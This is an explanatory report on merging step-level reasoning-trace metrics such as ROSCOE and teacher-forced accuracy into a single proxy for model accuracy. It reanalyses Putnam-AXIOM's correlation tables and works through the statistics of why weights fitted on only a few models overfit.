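# Combining step-level reasoning metrics into one proxy: simple averages, fitted weights and overfitting to the models tested

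## What the metrics measure and how they become one score

Large language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering. The text a model writes before its final answer is its *reasoning trace*. Most benchmarks ignore that text and record only *final-answer accuracy*, the share of problems on which the model's final answer is correct. (Some papers call this "boxed accuracy", because they ask the model to put its answer inside a LaTeX box.)

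Researchers have built many *step-level metrics* to examine reasoning traces. These are scores that a program computes from the individual steps and then summarises over the whole trace. One metric checks for steps that contradict each other, another for bad grammar, and another for steps unrelated to the question. Comparing two models therefore involves a long row of numbers for each, and people would prefer one number. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of university competition mathematics, describes the ideal as a single metric that is comparable across models and tracks the correctness of the reasoning.

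That number would be a *proxy*, a score that is easy to measure and stands in for a quantity that is hard or impossible to measure directly. Measuring reasoning quality directly means paying experts to read traces. In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) found it hard to get accurate labels from crowd workers even at more than $30 an hour, and their expert annotators needed about two and a half minutes for each short example. Since step-level metrics already exist, the obvious proxy is a *composite*, a single score that combines several of them.

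### A right answer from a wrong step

One of the arithmetic problems in *ROSCOE* goes roughly like this. Parker chews 4 pieces of gum a day and a pack holds 15 pieces. How many packs does he need for 30 days? Suppose a model writes:

1. In 30 days he chews 4 × 30 = 110 pieces.
2. 110 / 15 = 7.33, so he has to buy 8 packs.

The trace reaches the correct answer, 8, only because the rounding in step 2 happened to cancel the mistake in step 1. The correct working is 4 × 30 = 120 and 120 / 15 = 8, with no rounding needed. The trace still gets full marks for final-answer accuracy. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) report in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, that invalid traces with correct answers are easy to find on challenging problems, which is one reason to doubt accuracy as a target.

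### ROSCOE's four groups

ROSCOE is a suite of 18 automatic metrics. Each ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is meant to be the best score. The problem consists of sentences $s_1, \dots, s_T$, and the trace consists of steps $h_1, \dots, h_N$.

The largest group, *semantic alignment*, has ten metrics and asks how well each step matches some sentence of the problem. An embedding model turns every sentence into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors is close to 1 when the sentences mean similar things. The alignment of a step is its best match in the problem, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

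$$\text{r-align}(h_i \to s) = \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}$$

Faithfulness-Step is the mean of this quantity over the $N$ steps. Other metrics in the group compare the trace with a human-written reference solution. Missing Step, for instance, uses the reference step whose best match in the trace is weakest.

*Semantic similarity* drops the step-by-step comparison and embeds whole texts. Its Informativeness-Chain compares the entire trace with the entire problem:

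$$\text{Info-Chain} = \frac{1 + \cos(h, s)}{2}$$

*Logical inference* uses a classifier trained to tell whether one sentence contradicts another. If $p_{\text{contr}}(h_i, h_j)$ is the classifier's probability that steps $i$ and $j$ clash, then

$$\text{Self-Consistency} = 1 - \max_{i}\,\max_{j<i}\; p_{\text{contr}}(h_i, h_j)$$

so a single contradictory pair is enough to sink the score.

*Language coherence* covers grammar and fluency. It relies mainly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model, here the old GPT-2 Large, predicts a text. Low perplexity means fluent text, so Golovneva and colleagues invert it to keep 1 as the best score: $\text{Perplexity-Chain} = 1/\text{PPL}(h)$.

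None of these four formulas computes 4 times 30, so the wrong 110 can lower the scores only if it happens to change the output of the embedding model or the contradiction classifier. Otherwise, the faulty gum trace uses the problem's own words and numbers, its two steps agree with each other, and it is written in ordinary English. Golovneva and colleagues tried to make the embedding model sensitive to such errors by fine-tuning it on correct solutions paired with corrupted versions, some of which had shuffled numbers or arithmetic operations.

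Golovneva and colleagues first tested ROSCOE on reference solutions that they had corrupted on purpose and on 965 model-written traces from five datasets, which five experts labelled for errors. GPT-3 models wrote these traces, so the human evaluation measured how well a score separates flawed traces from sound ones when they all come from much the same system. That is close to what this report will call a *within-model correlation*, the agreement between proxy and correctness over the answers of a single model. Ranking models needs an *across-model correlation*, where each data point is one model's average score set against that model's accuracy. A good within-model correlation doesn't imply a good across-model one, because a metric might detect GPT-3's flawed traces and still give a terse model a lower average than a wordy model of equal skill.

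The original paper already warned that the scores have no fixed scale. They separated clean from corrupted traces well within a single dataset. But an Info-Chain threshold of about 0.95, set to catch repeated steps in one dataset of science explanations, would have flagged nearly every trace in another dataset, including the clean ones.

ROSCOE is still in use. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026) describes it alongside a newer approach, in which a second language model reads and grades the trace.

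### Language models as judges

These judges usually work from a short list of criteria. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the field's confusing vocabulary into four: groundedness (the step is true to the question and any supplied evidence), validity (the step contains no error), coherence (earlier steps supply what this one needs) and utility (the step helps reach the correct answer). The gum trace shows why one might score them separately, since its first step is grounded (it takes 4 and 30 correctly from the question) but invalid. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) follows the survey closely, with several judge models scoring traces from 1 to 5 on factuality, validity, coherence and utility. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) show the judge only the question and the steps up to the one it is grading, so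 that a later success can't affect the grade of an earlier step. Unlike cosine similarity, a judge can in principle check the multiplication, but it still returns several numbers per trace that have to be merged.

### Teacher-forced accuracy

One competitor to all of these skips the trace. *Teacher-forced accuracy* (TFA) is the share of tokens in a reference solution that a model predicts correctly when given all the preceding reference tokens. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.) Let the reference have $n$ tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and let $\hat{r}_t$ be the model's prediction at position $t$. The definition that Gulati and colleagues give then comes to

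$$\text{TFA} = \frac{\text{number of positions } t \text{ where } \hat{r}_t = r_t}{n}$$

If, for simplicity, each number and symbol in the reference "4 × 30 = 120" is one token, a model that gets the first four right and then predicts 110 scores 4/5. If the reference continues, the model's next prediction is based on the correct 120 rather than its own 110, so the error doesn't affect later predictions.

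TFA measures how well a model predicts somebody else's solution, without using the model's own trace. A model that would solve the problem by a different valid route can therefore score lower. But TFA needs no judge or labelled steps, and only one pass over the reference text.

### From steps to a trace score

Combining step-level metrics takes two stages, and papers often discuss only one of them. The first turns the scores of the steps into a score for the trace. *MM-PRM* (2025) lists the usual rules for a process reward model, which is a model trained to score each step. With step scores $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the common choices are

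$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i, \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_i p_i, \qquad \text{product} = \prod_i p_i$$

If the gum trace scores 0.1 on its bad first step and 0.9 on its second, the mean is 0.5, the minimum is 0.1 and the product is 0.09. The trace counts as mediocre by the mean but as failed by the minimum or the product.

*RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) uses the minimum step score as the score for the whole chain, on the argument that a chain of reasoning is only as good as its weakest step. Do and colleagues apply an even stricter rule to their human labels, under which a solution passes only if every step passes. The evidence doesn't clearly favour strict rules. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean was slightly better than the minimum at picking good solutions, but the minimum remained the default for the same weakest-step reason.

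The right way to combine step scores also depends on what a score means. If it is the probability that the step is correct, taking the product or the minimum is reasonable. Some reward models instead estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer from that step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that multiplying these estimates makes little sense because they depend on one another, and reports that using only the last step's score works much better.

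The product also shrinks with length, which is a problem when comparing models. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, and twenty give 0.36, though no step is any worse. The geometric mean, which is the $T$-th root of the product, gives 0.95 both times. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) applied both rules to identical step scores from a Qwen reward model and used each rule to pick the best of 32 solutions. The choices differed on 121 of 500 grade-school problems and 216 of 500 competition problems. The number of correct answers barely changed (447 under both rules on the first set, 372 and 369 on the second), so checking accuracy alone would have missed most of the disagreement. This test compared solutions to the same problem. The risk is probably greater when comparing models, because some habitually write three times as many steps as others, and the product would lower their scores for it.

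### From metrics to a composite

After the first stage, one averages each metric over a model's traces. The second stage merges these averages. Nearly every proposal is a weighted sum:

$$C = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_K x_K$$

Here $x_k$ is the model's score on metric $k$. *AdaRubric* (2026), which grades the actions of AI agents, specifies both stages. It takes a mean, geometric mean or minimum over steps for each criterion, then a weighted sum over the criteria. The proposals differ in where the weights come from.

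A *simple average* sets every weight to $1/K$. *Fitted weights* maximize the composite's agreement with accuracy or human ratings on a given dataset. A *sparse combination* gives all but a few metrics a weight of zero. Researchers can also choose weights by reasoning instead of fitting them to data. In *TRACE*, Kim and Yang (2026) give a weight of 0.7 to whether individual sentences form sound units of argument and 0.3 to the transitions between them, because they argue that the order of sentences doesn't matter if the sentences are badly formed.

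A simple average gives more weight to a quality that several metrics measure. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages a judge's ratings of faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. The first three correlate with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, so three quarters of the weight goes to what is nearly a single quality. *Brittlebench* (2026) used only the judge's overall score because its criteria all correlated at 0.9 or more. In ROSCOE, ten of the 18 metrics are alignment metrics, so they would make up more than half of a simple average.

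Rescaling puts the metrics on a common scale before they are weighted. Otherwise, the metric with the widest spread dominates the sum. Pathak and colleagues subtract 1 from each 1-to-5 rating and divide by 4. Where a metric has no natural range, one can rescale it using the lowest and highest values among the models tested, or subtract those models' mean and divide by their standard deviation. Both methods make the rescaled scores depend on which models were tested. Sharing a range doesn't by itself make metrics comparable. ROSCOE's metrics all fall between 0 and 1, but a perplexity of 20 becomes 0.05, while a typical cosine-based score is close to 1.

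*Sign alignment* makes "higher" mean "better" for every metric. Golovneva and colleagues defined their metrics this way. But in their results, the language-coherence group's best reported correlation with the human labels was 0.52 on one commonsense dataset and −0.18 on grade-school arithmetic, so the observed direction can differ from the intended one. Gulati and colleagues negated the metrics that counted errors and reported the absolute values of the correlations. Flipping each metric to whichever direction agrees with accuracy would itself involve a small amount of fitting.

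The following example applies the whole procedure to invented numbers. Models A, B and C are available when the composite is built, and model D becomes available later. The two metrics are a faithfulness score, where higher is better, and perplexity, where lower is better.

| Model | Faithfulness | Perplexity | F (rescaled) | P (rescaled, reversed) | Simple average | Fitted composite | Accuracy (%) |
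|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 0.92 | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 0.94 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 65 | 65 |
| D | 0.91 | 8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 | 30 | 60 |

Averaging the raw columns would be useless. Model A would rank first, with 6.45, only because its perplexity is the largest value in the columns. After rescaling and sign alignment, the simple average correctly ranks A last but wrongly ties B with C. The average's correlation with accuracy across the three models is 0.72.

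Fitting the weights to the first three models gives $30 + 40F - 10P$, which reproduces their accuracies exactly, for a correlation of 1.00. The negative weight on P means that fluent text scores slightly lower. The fourth model, D, is both fluent and accurate. The fitted composite gives it 30, the same as the worst model, although its accuracy is 60. Over all four models, the fitted composite's correlation drops to 0.59, while the simple average's barely changes, to 0.71. A sparse combination that uses only faithfulness does no better than the average here. Its correlation is 0.97 on the first three models but falls to 0.69 when the fourth is included.

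### Overfitting to models

The fitted composite is an example of *overfitting to models*, which means that its scores agree with accuracy on the models used to fit the weights but not on other models. Gulati and colleagues give this as the reason they could not find a usable weighted or sparse combination of the ROSCOE metrics.

Collecting more data per model, the usual cure for overfitting, doesn't fix this kind, because each model is only one row in the table. Testing A, B and C on ten thousand problems instead of five hundred would pin down their averages more precisely, but there would still be three rows, and the formula has three numbers to choose (two weights and a constant). It would therefore fit any three accuracies perfectly. Swapping the accuracies of A and C, for example, would change the weights but leave the fit perfect. With all 18 ROSCOE metrics and a constant, there are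 19 numbers to choose, so the formula could usually match the accuracies of even 19 models exactly, whether or not the metrics had anything to do with reasoning.

Published datasets can contain thousands of answers but cover only a few models. Kim and Yang's 26,300 question-and-answer samples came from seven models, and Pathak and colleagues tested nine. Fitting weights on individual answers would provide thousands of rows, but answers from one model share similar length, phrasing and layout. Those rows are useful for estimating which of that model's answers tend to be right, but provide very little evidence about how a model with a different style would score. Error bars have the same limitation when they come from resampling questions, as Zheng's confidence intervals do. Zheng notes that these intervals describe variation over questions only, not over new models.

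The number of models tested can make an evaluation look broader than it is, because some may belong to the same family. A *model family* is a group of models that share a developer, a base model or training data, and so tend to behave alike. Pathak and colleagues treat two of their nine models as a family because both came from the same distillation process, in which smaller models learn from the outputs of a larger one. Fitting a proxy on one of these models and testing it on the other is a weak test of how it would do on unrelated models. A *held-out family test* is stricter because the proxy is fitted without any member of a family, then tested on that family.

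## An attempt that failed both ways: Putnam-AXIOM

Gulati and colleagues wanted a proxy because a proof has no final answer to check. Many problems in the Putnam competition, an annual mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, ask for proofs or for answers too complicated to compare automatically. For 221 of the 522 problems in their benchmark, the researchers had to add a small extra step so that the solution would end in one checkable expression. A score computed from the working itself would make such rewriting unnecessary. (The benchmark's model scores are history by now. OpenAI's o1-preview led with 41.9%, while the prover described in Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 competition.)

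### The experiment

Gulati and colleagues tested their candidate proxies on problems from MATH, a dataset of American high-school competition questions, rather than on Putnam problems. To measure a correlation across models, they needed models that differed in accuracy, and the open models hardly differed on Putnam problems. The 14 in the paper's results table all scored between 1% and 11.5%. On MATH, the researchers could find some models that did very well and others that did badly.

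Putnam-AXIOM used 15 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. MATH has seven subjects: algebra, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra, number theory, prealgebra and precalculus. For each subject, the paper compared the models' scores on a metric with their final-answer accuracy, so each correlation uses 15 points, one per model.

They compared 22 metrics. Four use teacher forcing: TFA and three others, which replace TFA's count of correct predictions with the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With reference tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and question $q$, the cross-entropy is

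$$\text{TFCE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(r_t \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

and the perplexity is $\exp(\text{TFCE})$. *Bits per character* takes the same sum but divides it by the number of characters in the solution. Models cut text into tokens differently, so an average per token isn't comparable between them, whereas the number of characters is the same for everyone.

The remaining 18 metrics came from ROSCOE's released code, which Gulati and colleagues ran unchanged. In this set, Grammar Step Max and Perplexity Step Max replace two token-level metrics from the original 18 that Golovneva and colleagues defined in 2022.

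### The published correlations

Averaged over the seven subjects, TFA had a correlation of 0.66 with accuracy. Bits per character had 0.54, ignoring the sign, and the best ROSCOE metric, Informativeness Chain (the similarity between trace and problem), had 0.53. Semantic Coverage Chain, which compares the whole trace with the whole reference solution, came next at 0.49. No other ROSCOE metric got above 0.37. TFA was also ahead in every single subject, though on intermediate algebra only by 0.645 to 0.616. (How far to trust the 0.66 is a matter for the section on checking a proxy against accuracy.)

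Among the teacher-forcing metrics, cross-entropy correlated with accuracy at 0.48 and perplexity at 0.40. Perplexity is just the exponential of cross-entropy, so the two must rank the models identically on any one solution. The exponential stretches the gaps between the worst models, which is probably enough to explain the difference. A change of scale can therefore lower a metric's correlation with accuracy by this much without changing what it measures, and anyone who merges metrics has to choose a scale for each.

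The paper also lists a value of 0.20 for "Global ROSCOE", which is the average size of the individual correlations. There are 126 of these (18 metrics on seven subjects), and the mean of their absolute values is 0.200. The figure therefore describes how well a typical ROSCOE metric does alone, not how well a simple average of the metrics does.

Gulati and colleagues write very little about combining metrics. They report that "simple averaging performed poorly" and that they could find no weighted or sparse combination that didn't overfit to the models used for fitting. They refer the reader to a table for the full results, but it lists only single metrics.

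### Signs

The version that appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives every correlation as a positive number. That is fine for comparing the strength of single metrics, but it doesn't help explain an average, because an average adds the metrics with whatever signs they have.

Gulati and colleagues included the signs of the correlations in an earlier version of the paper, submitted to another conference, ICLR. The magnitudes are the same in both versions, so they evidently come from the same experiment. The table below gives the lowest, highest and average correlation across the seven subjects.

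| Metric | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFA | 0.632 | 0.718 | 0.662 |
| Bits per character | −0.568 | −0.507 | −0.540 |
| Cross-entropy | −0.505 | −0.442 | −0.475 |
| Perplexity (teacher-forced) | −0.441 | −0.381 | −0.403 |
| *ROSCOE:* | | | |
| Informativeness Chain | −0.616 | −0.460 | −0.526 |
| Semantic Coverage Chain | −0.559 | −0.437 | −0.486 |
| Informativeness Step | −0.338 | −0.146 | −0.246 |
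| Perplexity Step | −0.644 | 0.145 | −0.225 |
| Coherence Step vs Step | −0.367 | −0.085 | −0.212 |
| Grammar Step | −0.471 | 0.024 | −0.165 |
| Semantic Coverage Step | −0.228 | −0.039 | −0.148 |
| External Hallucination | −0.179 | −0.055 | −0.121 |
| Discourse Representation | −0.221 | −0.029 | −0.119 |
| Grammar Step Max | −0.173 | −0.033 | −0.092 |
| Faithfulness | −0.159 | 0.005 | −0.089 |
| Redundancy | −0.118 | 0.035 | −0.035 |
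| Repetition Step | −0.248 | 0.224 | 0.008 |
| Perplexity Chain | −0.029 | 0.190 | 0.085 |
| Perplexity Step Max | −0.256 | 0.388 | 0.097 |
| Reasoning Alignment | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.102 |
| Missing Step | 0.030 | 0.334 | 0.192 |
| Common Sense Error | 0.248 | 0.489 | 0.368 |

The teacher-forcing metrics correlate with accuracy in the expected direction. Lower cross-entropy is better, so its correlation with accuracy should be negative, and it is in every subject.

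The ROSCOE results are messier. Informativeness Chain correlates negatively with accuracy in all seven subjects, so the more accurate models tended to write traces that looked less like the problem. Semantic Coverage Chain also correlates negatively in every subject, which is more surprising because it measures resemblance to a correct solution. Gulati and colleagues single out these two ROSCOE metrics as somewhat comparable across models. They are the most consistent of the ROSCOE metrics that correlate strongly with accuracy, but ranking models from highest to lowest score on either one would roughly reverse their order by accuracy.

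This may happen because a weak model often restates the question and stays close to its wording, while a strong model writes pages of algebra. The two metrics also rise and fall together across subjects, never more than 0.06 apart. This suggests that both depend mostly on some general property of the trace, such as its length or its share of formulas, and much less on what they compare it with. The paper doesn't test either idea.

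### Which direction is "good"?

Before concluding that an average counted Informativeness Chain backwards, one has to know whether a high score on each metric is meant to be good or bad. The names can mislead. Golovneva and colleagues defined "Common Sense Error" (they called it Commonsense) as 1 minus a penalty for missing background knowledge, so a high score is good and the correlation of +0.37 has the sign they would have hoped for. A high score is also good for Missing Step and for the perplexity metrics, which are inverted.

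Semantic Coverage Step is an exception that Golovneva and colleagues seem to have overlooked. It is the absolute difference between how closely the reference matches the problem and how closely the trace does, so a trace identical to the reference would score 0, which is meant to signal failure.

Without that metric and the two "Max" metrics, which the 2022 paper doesn't define, 15 are left. Ten of those have a negative average correlation on these models, which is the wrong sign, though some are only barely negative.

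This assumes that the released code follows the published definitions. The ICML paper doesn't settle the matter. Its full table puts a minus sign before the name of every ROSCOE metric, but the signs are best ignored, because the researchers can't have negated every metric. Missing Step had a correlation of +0.192 in the earlier version. Negating the metric would have changed this to −0.192, but the later table still shows +0.192 beside "−Missing Step".

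For some pairs of similar metrics, an average that treats both members alike must count one of them backwards, whichever direction the code uses. Perplexity Step and Perplexity Chain both measure how predictable GPT-2 finds the text, the first with less of the preceding trace as context and the second with more. They should share a direction, but their averages are −0.225 and +0.085. Reasoning Alignment and Semantic Coverage Chain both measure similarity to the reference solution, the first step by step and the second as whole texts, and their averages are +0.102 and −0.486.

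### Reversals between subjects

Giving each metric a fixed sign wouldn't be enough, because seven of the 18 ROSCOE metrics change sign between subjects. Perplexity Step varies the most, from −0.644 on algebra to +0.145 on precalculus. On algebra it was clearly the best ROSCOE metric and second only to TFA overall. On intermediate algebra, where one would expect a similar result, its value was only −0.081.

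For example, Repetition Step's correlations in the seven subjects are 0.006, −0.110, 0.035, 0.134, −0.248, 0.014 and 0.224. Their absolute values average 0.11, but the positive and negative values nearly cancel, so the reported average is 0.008. A composite with one weight per metric would gain almost nothing from Repetition Step, whatever the weight. Separate weights for each subject could exploit the pattern, if there is one, but would require fitting seven times as many numbers.

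There may well be no pattern. With 15 models, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.51 to be significant at the usual 5% level. None of Repetition Step's values comes close, nor does Perplexity Step's +0.145. So the table doesn't prove that fluent text goes with accuracy in precalculus, though it does show that the strong result on algebra did not predict the results in the other six subjects.

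Only seven of the 126 ROSCOE correlations pass that threshold, and all seven are negative. Chance alone would produce about six if the tests were independent, but they aren't, since the same models appear in all of them. Six of the seven belong to Informativeness Chain and Semantic Coverage Chain, so those two metrics probably reflect something real about these models. The seventh is Perplexity Step on algebra.

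### Why the simple average did poorly

The signed table makes it possible to estimate what a simple average would have scored. Suppose one first standardises every metric, so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the models. Let $\bar r$ be the average correlation of the $K$ metrics with accuracy, and let $\bar\rho$ be the average correlation between pairs of metrics. The covariance of the composite with (standardised) accuracy is then $\bar r$, and the composite's variance is $1/K + (1 - 1/K)\bar\rho$, which gives

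$$\text{corr}(\text{average}, \text{accuracy}) = \frac{\bar r}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{K} + \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\bar\rho}}$$

Averaging helps when the metrics correlate with accuracy but only weakly with one another, because their separate errors then cancel and the denominator shrinks. Here the numerator is close to zero, because the signed averages in the table have a mean of only −0.09 over the 18 ROSCOE metrics.

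Gulati and colleagues didn't publish the correlations between metrics, so any value of $\bar\rho$ is a guess. If it is 0.2, the composite's correlation with accuracy would be about −0.18, meaning that models with a better average ROSCOE score would be slightly worse at mathematics.

The doubt about whether higher scores are better for some metrics in the code hardly affects this. If the three perplexity rows are raw perplexities, or the five metrics named after faults (Common Sense Error, Missing Step, External Hallucination, Redundancy and Repetition Step) count faults, or both, reversing those metrics leaves $\bar r$ between −0.08 and −0.14.

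Flipping every metric to whichever direction agrees with accuracy on average, which is already a mild form of fitting, would double the numerator to 0.18. With $\bar\rho$ still at 0.2, the composite would reach 0.37, but Informativeness Chain alone gets 0.53 once its sign is reversed. The flipped average would beat it only if the metrics were almost unrelated to each other, with $\bar\rho$ below about 0.07, and would beat TFA only if $\bar\rho$ were below about 0.02. Such low values seem unlikely, because eleven of the 18 metrics come from the same embedding model and several are close variants of one another.

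So wrong signs are only part of the explanation. Most of the metrics had very little to do with accuracy on these models in either direction, and a simple average gives each of them the same vote as the two that did. (These are estimates from correlations averaged over seven subjects, so the second decimal means little. If Gulati and colleagues averaged the raw scores without standardising, the result could have been quite different.)

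ROSCOE can do well on MATH. Golovneva and colleagues first tested it on corrupted solutions that included some from MATH. They measured how well the metrics separated these from sound solutions using Somers' D, a rank correlation on which 1 means perfect separation. With their fine-tuned embedding model, which Gulati and colleagues later used, the best semantic-alignment result was 0.94 and the best semantic-similarity result was 0.92. The fine-tuning data had included MATH.

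The two tests measure different things. Golovneva and colleagues reported each metric's best result across the types of corruption, so a metric could score well by detecting one kind of damage, such as a repeated step, in texts that were otherwise alike. The traces of 15 models differ in length, notation, layout and much else, and a metric that is sensitive to a repeated step may be just as sensitive to those differences. Golovneva and colleagues intended one metric, Reasoning Alignment, as a direct check of correctness, but its average correlation with accuracy here was only 0.10. Most of the others detect particular faults, and adding up their scores gives a good measure of ability only if those faults are what separates strong models from weak ones.

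### What Gulati and colleagues didn't publish

Fitting should be able to find the negative weight that Informativeness Chain needs. A sparse combination could put all its weight on that metric and score 0.53 on these models.

It would even hold up across subjects, unless the metric were chosen on algebra. The ROSCOE metric with the strongest correlation on any other subject is Informativeness Chain, which then gets at least 0.46 on all the remaining subjects. Choosing on algebra gives Perplexity Step, with a negative weight, which averages 0.16 on the remaining six subjects.

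This makes the reported failure of sparse combinations harder to interpret. Perhaps Gulati and colleagues were looking for a combination that beats the best single metric, or one that beats TFA. Perhaps Informativeness Chain itself works on some of the 15 models and not on the rest. The tables can't tell these apart, because every correlation in them uses the same 15 models. To judge the claim about overfitting, a reader would need several things that neither version of the paper gives:

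- the fitting method, for instance ordinary least squares or a method that pushes small weights to zero, and how many metrics a "sparse" combination could keep
- whether they fitted one set of weights per subject or a single set for all seven
- which models they used for fitting and which they held back
- the weights
- the correlation with accuracy on the fitted models and on the held-back ones
- the correlation that the simple average achieved, and whether they rescaled the metrics or aligned their signs first

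The choice of held-back models matters most. The discussion of the experiment doesn't list the 15 models, but they may have resembled the 14 open models in the paper's Putnam results, which include four versions of Gemma, three of DeepSeek-Math, and two each of Qwen2-Math, Mistral and Llama. Failure would be strong evidence against the weights if the researchers fitted them on a model's base version and tested them on its instruction-tuned version. It would be less surprising if they held out a whole family, and the weights might still work on models more similar to those used for fitting.

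Without these details, the paper doesn't show how large the drop was or whether a more cautious method would have avoided it. There is no reason to doubt that the failure happened, since the researchers had nothing to gain by inventing it and overfitting was to be expected with 18 weights and only 15 models. But the failure doesn't show that the metrics are useless in combination, because weights fitted on so few models would probably have failed on new ones even if the metrics were useful together.

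## Why fitted weights fail with few models: the statistics

With only fifteen models, a weighted sum of random numbers can match their accuracies. This doesn't depend on what the metrics measure, so it applies to ROSCOE's 18 metrics, a judge's ratings or any other scores in a composite.

### Exact fits from noise

Suppose there are $n$ models and $p$ metrics. Let $a_i$ be the accuracy of model $i$ and $x_{ik}$ its score on metric $k$. *Least squares*, the standard way of fitting weights, chooses a constant $w_0$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_p$ that make

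$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i - w_0 - w_1x_{i1} - \dots - w_px_{ip}\right)^2$$

as small as possible. The sum is zero if the composite reproduces every accuracy exactly, which means solving $n$ equations with $p+1$ unknowns. A solution exists for any accuracies whatever if the metrics and the constant include $n$ linearly independent columns (none is a weighted sum of the others). For 15 models, 14 such metrics and the constant are enough. Columns from a random-number generator are practically always independent in this sense, so 14 noise metrics give a perfect fit.

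With all 18 metrics, infinitely many sets of weights fit the first 15 models perfectly. Some of these sets predict an accuracy of 30% for a 16th model and others predict 90%, unless its scores are a weighted combination of the other models' scores.

Fewer metrics can't guarantee an exact fit, but they still produce an impressive one. The usual measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that the composite reproduces. It equals the square of the correlation between composite and accuracy on the fitted models. Subtract the mean accuracy from each model's accuracy. The 15 differences sum to zero, so as a vector they have only 14 independent directions in which to point. Each noise metric gives least squares one more random direction to work with, and a random direction captures on average an equal share, $1/(n-1)$, of the vector's squared length. Therefore

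$$\text{expected } R^2 = \frac{p}{n-1}$$

Fitting weights for ten metrics of pure noise to the accuracies of 15 models gives an expected R² of 10/14, or 0.71, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed, the fitted combination would exceed the correlation of 0.66 that TFA achieved in *Putnam-AXIOM* about 94% of the time.

The damage appears on new models. For normally distributed metrics, the expected squared error of the fitted composite on a new model is

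$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n-2}{n-p-2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance that even the ideal weights would leave unexplained. When the metrics are noise, this is simply the variance of accuracy. The table sets that variance to 1.

| Noise metrics | Expected $R^2$ on the 15 fitted models | Expected squared error on a new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (predict the mean) | 0 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.39 |
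| 5 | 0.36 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 4.62 |
| 12 | 0.86 | 13.87 |
| 14 | 1.00 | no finite average |

The fit improves steadily down the table while the predictions get worse. With ten metrics, guessing the mean would give far better predictions than the fitted weights.

Psychologists have known about this for a long time, because they often combine test scores to select students or employees. In a history of the subject, de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019), in *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, quote a 1931 warning by Larson that a fitted correlation is likely to be "deceptively large". Larson also worked out a correction. The version in common use today is

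$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1-R^2)\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

which turns the 0.71 from ten noise metrics into exactly zero. The correction gives a more honest estimate of how good the fit is, but the weights stay as bad as they were. With 14 metrics it breaks down completely, since it divides zero by zero.

### Picking only a few metrics

A sparse combination has fewer weights, but it can still overfit because researchers choose its metrics by how well they fit. Three noise metrics chosen in advance have an expected $R^2$ of 0.21. Keeping the best-fitting set out of the 816 ways to pick three metrics from 18 raises that expected value.

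The effect is already large with a single metric. On 15 models, a noise metric reaches an absolute correlation of 0.53 with accuracy about 4% of the time. (That was the score of Informativeness Chain, the best ROSCOE metric. The exact figures are 0.526 and 4.4%.) The chance that at least one of 18 independent noise metrics gets there is

$$1 - (1-0.044)^{18} \approx 0.55$$

Suppose the researchers add metrics one at a time, always taking the one that helps most. The best of 16 to 18 noise metrics typically explains about 30% of the remaining variance. After three steps, roughly $0.7^3 = 0.34$ of the variance is left unexplained, so the three chosen metrics together reach a correlation of about 0.8 with accuracy. Searching all 816 sets of three would give a correlation at least as high.

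Real metrics are correlated, which lowers these figures because there are fewer independent chances of a lucky result. If the 18 metrics behaved like eight independent ones, the 55% would fall to about 30%, still far above the 4% for one metric chosen beforehand.

Agreement over seven subjects doesn't help much either. Suppose a metric really measures sentence length, and the 15 models' accuracies happen to correlate with it. A model that writes long sentences in algebra probably writes them in geometry too, and models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the other, so the same coincidence would appear seven times. Gulati and colleagues give Informativeness Chain a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 ± 0.05, which matches the result of treating the seven subjects as independent measurements. The standard interval for a correlation of 0.53 over 15 independent models runs from 0.02 to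 0.82. This wider interval is the relevant one for new models, since the narrow interval is a reasonable guide to how the metric would do on an eighth subject with the same models.

### Fifteen models that count as six

Even the wide interval assumes that the 15 models are independent, and models from one family aren't. Survey researchers have the same difficulty when they interview several people from each household. Their remedy is the *design effect*, the factor by which such grouping inflates the variance of an average. If each group has $m$ members and $r$ is the correlation between members of the same group, then

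$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)r$$

In the design effect, $1 + (m-1)r$, the 1 stands for each member's own variance and $(m-1)r$ for what it shares with the other members of its group. With 15 models in five families of three and a within-family correlation of 0.7, the design effect is $1 + 2 \times 0.7 = 2.4$. The 15 models therefore provide as much information about the average as about six independent models ($15/2.4 \approx 6$).

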